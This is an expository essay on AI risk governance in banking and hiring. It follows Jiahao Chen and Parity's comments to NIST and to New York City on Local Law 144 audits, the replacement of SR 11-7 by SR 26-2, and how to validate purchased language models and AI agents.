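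Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 30 defaults. It knows that 30 of its approvals were mistakes, but any number of the 400 applicants it refused, from none to all, might have repaid. The bank refused them for a reason, and they may differ from approved applicants with similar incomes in ways the data don't record, so it can't safely assume that the two groups are alike.

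Parity argued that the only way to measure this is to lend to some people the model predicts will default. If the bank approves a random 40 of the 400 and 30 of them repay, about 300 of the 400 would probably have repaid, give or take about 50. At $3,000 per default, the ten bad loans cost $30,000. The people who default also end up with debts they can't pay, which Parity did not discuss.

Some measures of fairness need both kinds of missing data. One of them, which Kallus and colleagues also analyse, compares how often creditworthy people in each group get a loan:

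P(approved | group a, would repay) − P(approved | group b, would repay)

This is arguably fairer to the lender than comparing raw approval rates, since it allows for real differences in credit risk. But a card lender doesn't know a refused applicant's race or whether the person would have repaid. Parity complained that regulators put little pressure on lenders to measure fairness this way. Because the data are missing, regulators would first have to require some lenders to run experiments like the one above.

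Other industries have the same problem. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so a hiring model can look accurate while it turns away good candidates.

### The NIST workshop and the framework

On 29 March 2022, at NIST's second workshop on the framework, Chen sat on a panel about managing AI risks with Vincent Southerland of New York University School of Law and Grace Yee of Adobe. By then NIST was introducing him as Parity's chief technology officer. *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the workshop covered a common vocabulary for risk and the need to manage risk throughout a system's life, but it doesn't attribute these points to anyone. The agenda, NIST (2022), lists two readings for Chen's panel without indicating who suggested them, so they aren't evidence of his views.

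NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023. It has four functions, which NIST described at the workshop roughly as follows:

- **Govern:** build a culture of risk management in the organisation.
- **Map:** establish the context of an AI system and use it to frame the risks.
- **Measure:** analyse, assess and track those risks.
- **Manage:** deal with the risks, to increase the benefits and reduce the harm.

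For the credit card model, mapping would include noticing that students will apply. Measuring would include testing the model on students. If the model did badly, managing the risk could mean retraining it or not using it for students. Governing would settle who can make that decision.

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each function. The part on Govern overlaps a good deal with Parity's requests:

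| Parity's request | The Playbook on Govern |
|---|---|
| Learn from bank rules | Cites SR 11-7 repeatedly and describes both the three lines of defence and "effective challenge" |
| Document models and data | Suggests recording the training data, assumptions, limits, alternatives and test results |
| Test and monitor | Suggests separating testing from development and setting a schedule for monitoring |
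| Consider the cost of review | Directs resources to the most serious risks and accepts that three lines may be impractical for small organisations |
| Make strict requirements | Offers suggestions only |

The overlap doesn't show that Parity influenced NIST. SR 11-7 was already ten years old and well known, and NIST had other sources of advice on banking. For example, Agus Sudjianto of Wells Fargo spoke on the Govern panel, and the panel's reading list included a paper on machine learning and US fair lending.

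NIST could not grant the last request. According to the Wiley summary, Congress had directed it to develop a "voluntary" framework. NIST also leaves each organisation to set the difficult numbers. The Playbook has firms document how much drift they consider acceptable but gives no limit. The automated system that Kurshan, Shen and Chen proposed in 2020 has the same weakness.

### Would firms follow a voluntary framework?

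Writing for Parity, O'Sullivan predicted that the "vast majority of enterprises" would fail to take up such a framework without enough pressure from regulators. According to the letter, large companies rarely reduce risks unless someone requires it, and many are afraid to look for bias at all. Those in regulated industries worry that an audit will produce evidence for a fine, while others worry that a bad result will derail the project.

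The letter's main evidence is that banks had struggled to comply even with mandatory rules. Most were still behind on the BCBS 239 data standard years after the 2016 target. This shows compliance is hard for large, old organisations with many separate computer systems. It is weaker evidence about a younger company with one AI product, and it doesn't show how many firms would try to comply.

The letter also calls SR 11-7 a "regulation". It was non-binding too, and banks followed it because of their examiners, which fits Parity's argument better. Without examiners, the AI RMF could closely resemble SR 11-7 on paper and have much less effect. Pressure could also come from outside the regulators, such as from a large customer that makes the framework a condition of a contract.

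The prediction is plausible, but Parity gave no adoption figures or deadline and did not define adoption. A firm could list its AI systems, skip the independent testing and still say it follows the AI RMF. Surveys of whether companies use the framework would therefore be a poor test of the prediction. A better test would be how often reviewers at unregulated firms have delayed or stopped a launch.

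In late July 2026, NIST had a notice on the Playbook's page that it was updating the framework, AI RMF 1.0, and would update the Playbook afterwards.

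## Generative AI and the replacement of SR 11-7, 2022–2026

Chen founded Responsible AI LLC in September 2022, while NIST was still drafting its voluntary framework. The firm defines a responsible AI system as one whose builders and operators take account of the needs of several groups of stakeholders. These needs often conflict, so the main task is to manage the conflicts throughout the system's life. Companies often treat responsible AI instead as a checklist of concerns, such as fairness, privacy and security, to complete before launch.

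For example, a job applicant may want to keep a disability private, but an auditor can't tell whether hiring software treats disabled people fairly without knowing who is disabled. A checklist with separate boxes for privacy and fairness could miss this conflict. But the definition doesn't settle whose needs come first, so someone must still have the authority to decide.

### New York City's hiring law

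Unlike the AI RMF, New York City's Local Law 144 is enforceable. It bars employers from using certain AI tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates receive notice (Inside Privacy, 2022). The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool* (Schmidt and Hendrick, 2022) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received so many comments on its draft rules that it postponed enforcement to 15 April and planned a second hearing.

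Chen wrote to the department twice in his own name. His first letter, from October 2022, is among the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). It applies several lessons from banking to hiring. Most employers buy these tools, so the vendor holds the code and training data while the employer holds the data on its applicants. An auditor needs both to tell whether a tool suits a particular employer. Chen also warned that people who fear stigma are more likely to decline to state their race or disability, so those who decline are not a random sample.

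In his second letter, Chen (2023) pointed out that a tool can pass a bias audit even if it is no good at choosing workers. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would favour no group, and an AI tool trained on bad data could amount to "a very expensive coin flip". He wanted audits to test whether a tool's data can predict anything useful, which bank validation already covers. Liz O'Sullivan made a similar point in Parity's letter to the DCWP, and added that a tool could discriminate when assessing engineers and still pass if its results for nurses were good enough to hide it.

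### Illustration: seven candidates out of seventeen

The city's audits rely on an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. An example in the department's revised rules had 17 candidates who were women and Native American or Alaska Native. The tool selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.789, which implies that the highest selection rate was about 52%. The table also shows what would have happened if the tool had selected one fewer or one more.

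| Selected out of 17 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 41% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 47% | 0.90 |

Changing a single decision would turn a suspicious result into a comfortable pass. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%, so the data are consistent with either no disparity or a large one.

Chen asked the city to require tests of statistical significance or let auditors leave out very small groups. He had already objected to the 0.8 threshold, which he traced to a 1971 meeting in California where officials compromised between 70% and 90%. Fred Oswald of Rice University told the DCWP that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail that threshold, while rates of 76% and 95% pass.

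Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an audit reports that a category had only one applicant, who was not hired, anyone who knows that applicant learns the outcome. Leaving the category out protects the applicant but hides any discrimination against that group. Chen's other suggestion, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published figures, which makes those for small groups even less reliable.

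### Who checks the auditors?

Chen warned the city that an auditor has a reason to please a company that might hire it again. In his second letter, he said a contract could make this worse by letting the company restrict the tests, demand approval before publication or put the whole audit under attorney-client privilege. The company could then publish only what the law required and any flattering results. But he worried that a strict ban on auditors with a "financial interest" could exclude anyone who charged a fee.

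His own firm sold audits, so he had a stake in that last point. He also recommended that the city invest in its own auditors and regulators, who would have overseen hiring somewhat as examiners oversee banks, by assessing whether the private audits needed checking.

His other enforcement proposal was for regulators to favour companies that had voluntarily adopted the AI RMF. This was weaker because companies can easily claim to have adopted the framework.

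### Language models and a job with the city

Chen discussed large language models on a podcast from the audit firm BABL AI in March 2023. *Interrogating Large Language Models with Jiahao Chen* (Brown, 2023) covered, among other topics, whether systems like ChatGPT reason, how a business can tell if one is useful and safe, and what guardrails it needs. The episode also compared black-box testing, in which an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, with white-box testing, in which the auditor can look inside the model. The episode description doesn't give Chen's answers.

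Chen's firm, Responsible AI LLC, published a newsletter called *This month in Responsible AI*. In December 2022, its summary of the month's language model news complained that people were ignoring ethical harms in the rush to show progress.

In mid-January 2024 Chen became New York City's director of AI and machine learning, according to City & State's *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?* (2024). The city's technology office described the job as leading its "comprehensive AI strategy". A different department, the DCWP, was responsible for the hiring law. An undated biography from Responsible AI LLC describes Chen as an independent consultant whose clients include sovereign wealth funds, start-ups and government agencies.

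### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the three bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the guidance Chen's work had started from, with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or go beyond traditional community banking.

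| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Validation before use | Expected, with temporary exceptions | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with controls |
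| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed minimum |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific provision | Outside the scope |

The new text, which the FDIC issued jointly with the other two agencies, is organised around materiality. This combines a model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. A model that scores every card applicant is clearly material. A bank may need only to list an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

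The guidance's legal force has barely changed. The agencies said in 2018 that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, and that disclaimer now appears in the guidance itself.

Several changes relate to the complaints that Kurshan, Shen and Chen made in 2020. According to SR 26-2, when reviewers can't read a model weight by weight, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Benchmarking is probably the safer choice, because explanation methods can be unstable.

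The 2020 paper also criticized slow reviews. Under SR 26-2, a bank whose fraud model suddenly fails could use a retrained one before validation is complete, if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Less material models can also get lighter reviews.

It is less clear whether the new guidance addresses infrequent monitoring, another of the paper's complaints. The agencies removed the yearly minimum without setting a faster schedule, so a careless bank could now monitor even less often. The agencies call for clear roles but don't limit the number of committees, and each bank still chooses its own thresholds.

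The narrower definition may also leave some models unreviewed. CRA, a consulting firm that sells model risk services, suggests in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the definition could exclude k-means clustering, a machine learning method that banks use to sort customers into groups. CRA also notes that SR 26-2 describes model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", while SR 11-7 also mentioned reputational damage. A biased credit model may harm applicants long before it costs the bank money, so a bank that judges materiality only by financial consequences could give the model too little attention.

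SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. The agencies called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its own governance practices. Ordinary machine learning remains in scope, so if an AI agent uses a conventional credit score to process an application, SR 26-2 covers the score but not the agent. In July 2026 CRA reported that the agencies were planning a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. NIST published a generative AI profile to accompany the AI RMF in 2024, but it is also voluntary.

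### Validating a language model the bank didn't build

A bank might buy a language model to answer customers' questions about its credit cards. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks would make a "category error" if they treated such a system only as a model. It calculates an output, as a model does, but it can also carry out tasks, as software does, and the bank buys it as a service. Banks usually manage the risks of models, software and services separately.

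Hsu wrote that standard validation techniques "cannot be applied" to generative AI, and that banks should use evaluations, or "evals", which score the system on tasks such as answering factual questions. The first claim seems too strong, because several of the practices he recommends closely resemble what bank validators already do.

| Bank practice | For the purchased language model |
|---|---|
| Inventory and risk rating | Carries over, if the bank records each use and the vendor's version |
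| Review of design and training data | Mostly fails, because the vendor may not disclose them |
| Sensitivity analysis | Carries over in a new form: reword a question and see whether the answer changes |
| Back-testing | Works only where someone can establish the right answer |
| Benchmarking | Carries over: run a second model and compare the answers |
| Stress testing | Needs new methods, such as "red teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
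| Monitoring | Carries over, but has to catch changes the vendor makes |

The problem in the second row arises even with conventional models. Under SR 26-2, a bank should understand a vendor model's design and development data, although the agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. A bank can partly compensate by doing more of its own tests. But a language model accepts almost any question, so the tests cover only a tiny part of what customers might ask.

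Hsu also suggests using the model's written, step-by-step reasoning to find and fix errors. This could help, but validators should be as careful with it as with a SHAP chart, since a plausible explanation of an answer may not describe how the model produced it.

### Illustration: an update nobody announced

In this invented example, the language model answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. The vendor updates it, and the error rate rises to 4%, so customers receive 200 more wrong answers a day. If the bank's next test is 90 days away, customers will receive 18,000 extra wrong answers before then.

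Suppose instead that the bank checks a random 500 answers every day and raises an alarm if at least 17 are wrong. Before the update, the sample contains 10 errors on average, and the bank would get a false alarm on about 3% of days. After the update, the average is 20, so each daily check has nearly an 80% chance of catching the problem. But someone has to mark 500 answers a day, and it may be cheaper to negotiate a contract that lets the bank keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

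### Does bank practice assume that models stand still?

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that SR 11-7 largely assumes a validated model will behave consistently until its next review, while some AI agents keep changing how they make decisions after launch. They describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and depends on another company's language model. An update to the language model could change the fund's returns without triggering an alert, because no single component is broken.

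Their evidence that firms are unprepared is mixed. In a LinkedIn poll, 88% of finance professionals reported having no working governance framework for AI agents, but the respondents were self-selected. Regulatory filings provide better evidence. Only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy, though this is weak evidence about banks with SR 11-7 programmes.

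The criticism is also stronger for some systems than for others. SR 11-7 required monitoring between reviews and new validation after a material change, so it didn't assume that models never change. But full validation every month would be very expensive. A firm can reduce the need for this by keeping the model fixed. HireVue, a video interview company, told the DCWP that it uses only "locked" hiring models, partly to avoid treating applicants differently from day to day. A bank could do the same with a language model if the vendor agreed, although a locked model may become outdated.

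According to CRA, the UK and Canada are including AI in their guidance on model risk instead of making an exception for it, and the Canadian definition of a model covers essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output. This avoids the gap in SR 26-2, and banks already have staff and procedures for the work. But a bank may fill in the usual forms for an agent and miss what the agent can do.

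Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, try to adapt the bank approach to agents. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They start from the standard formula for credit losses and replace each part:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost × amount owed

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

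The blast radius is how much the action can affect. Suppose an agent issues refunds of up to $5,000, one in 1,000 is wrong, and the bank loses 80% of each wrong refund. The expected harm is at most 0.001 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $4 per refund. Cutting the limit to $500 reduces that maximum to 40 cents, even if the agent makes as many mistakes.

Limits like this matter most when nobody can undo the action. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't replace prevention for irreversible harm, but they assume that a reviewer can't stop the action in time. A bank can sometimes avoid that situation by requiring a person to approve each large payment before it goes out. These approvals take up some of the time the bank hoped to save by using an agent.

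Nagaraj and Lee also warn about many firms relying on the same model. If 100 banks use different models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, an average of one fails each month, and the chance of ten or more failing together is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance each month that they all fail together. Nagaraj and Lee's own numbers are only illustrative, so they don't measure the size of this risk today. A bank's validators couldn't measure it by testing their own system, because it depends on how many other banks use the same model.
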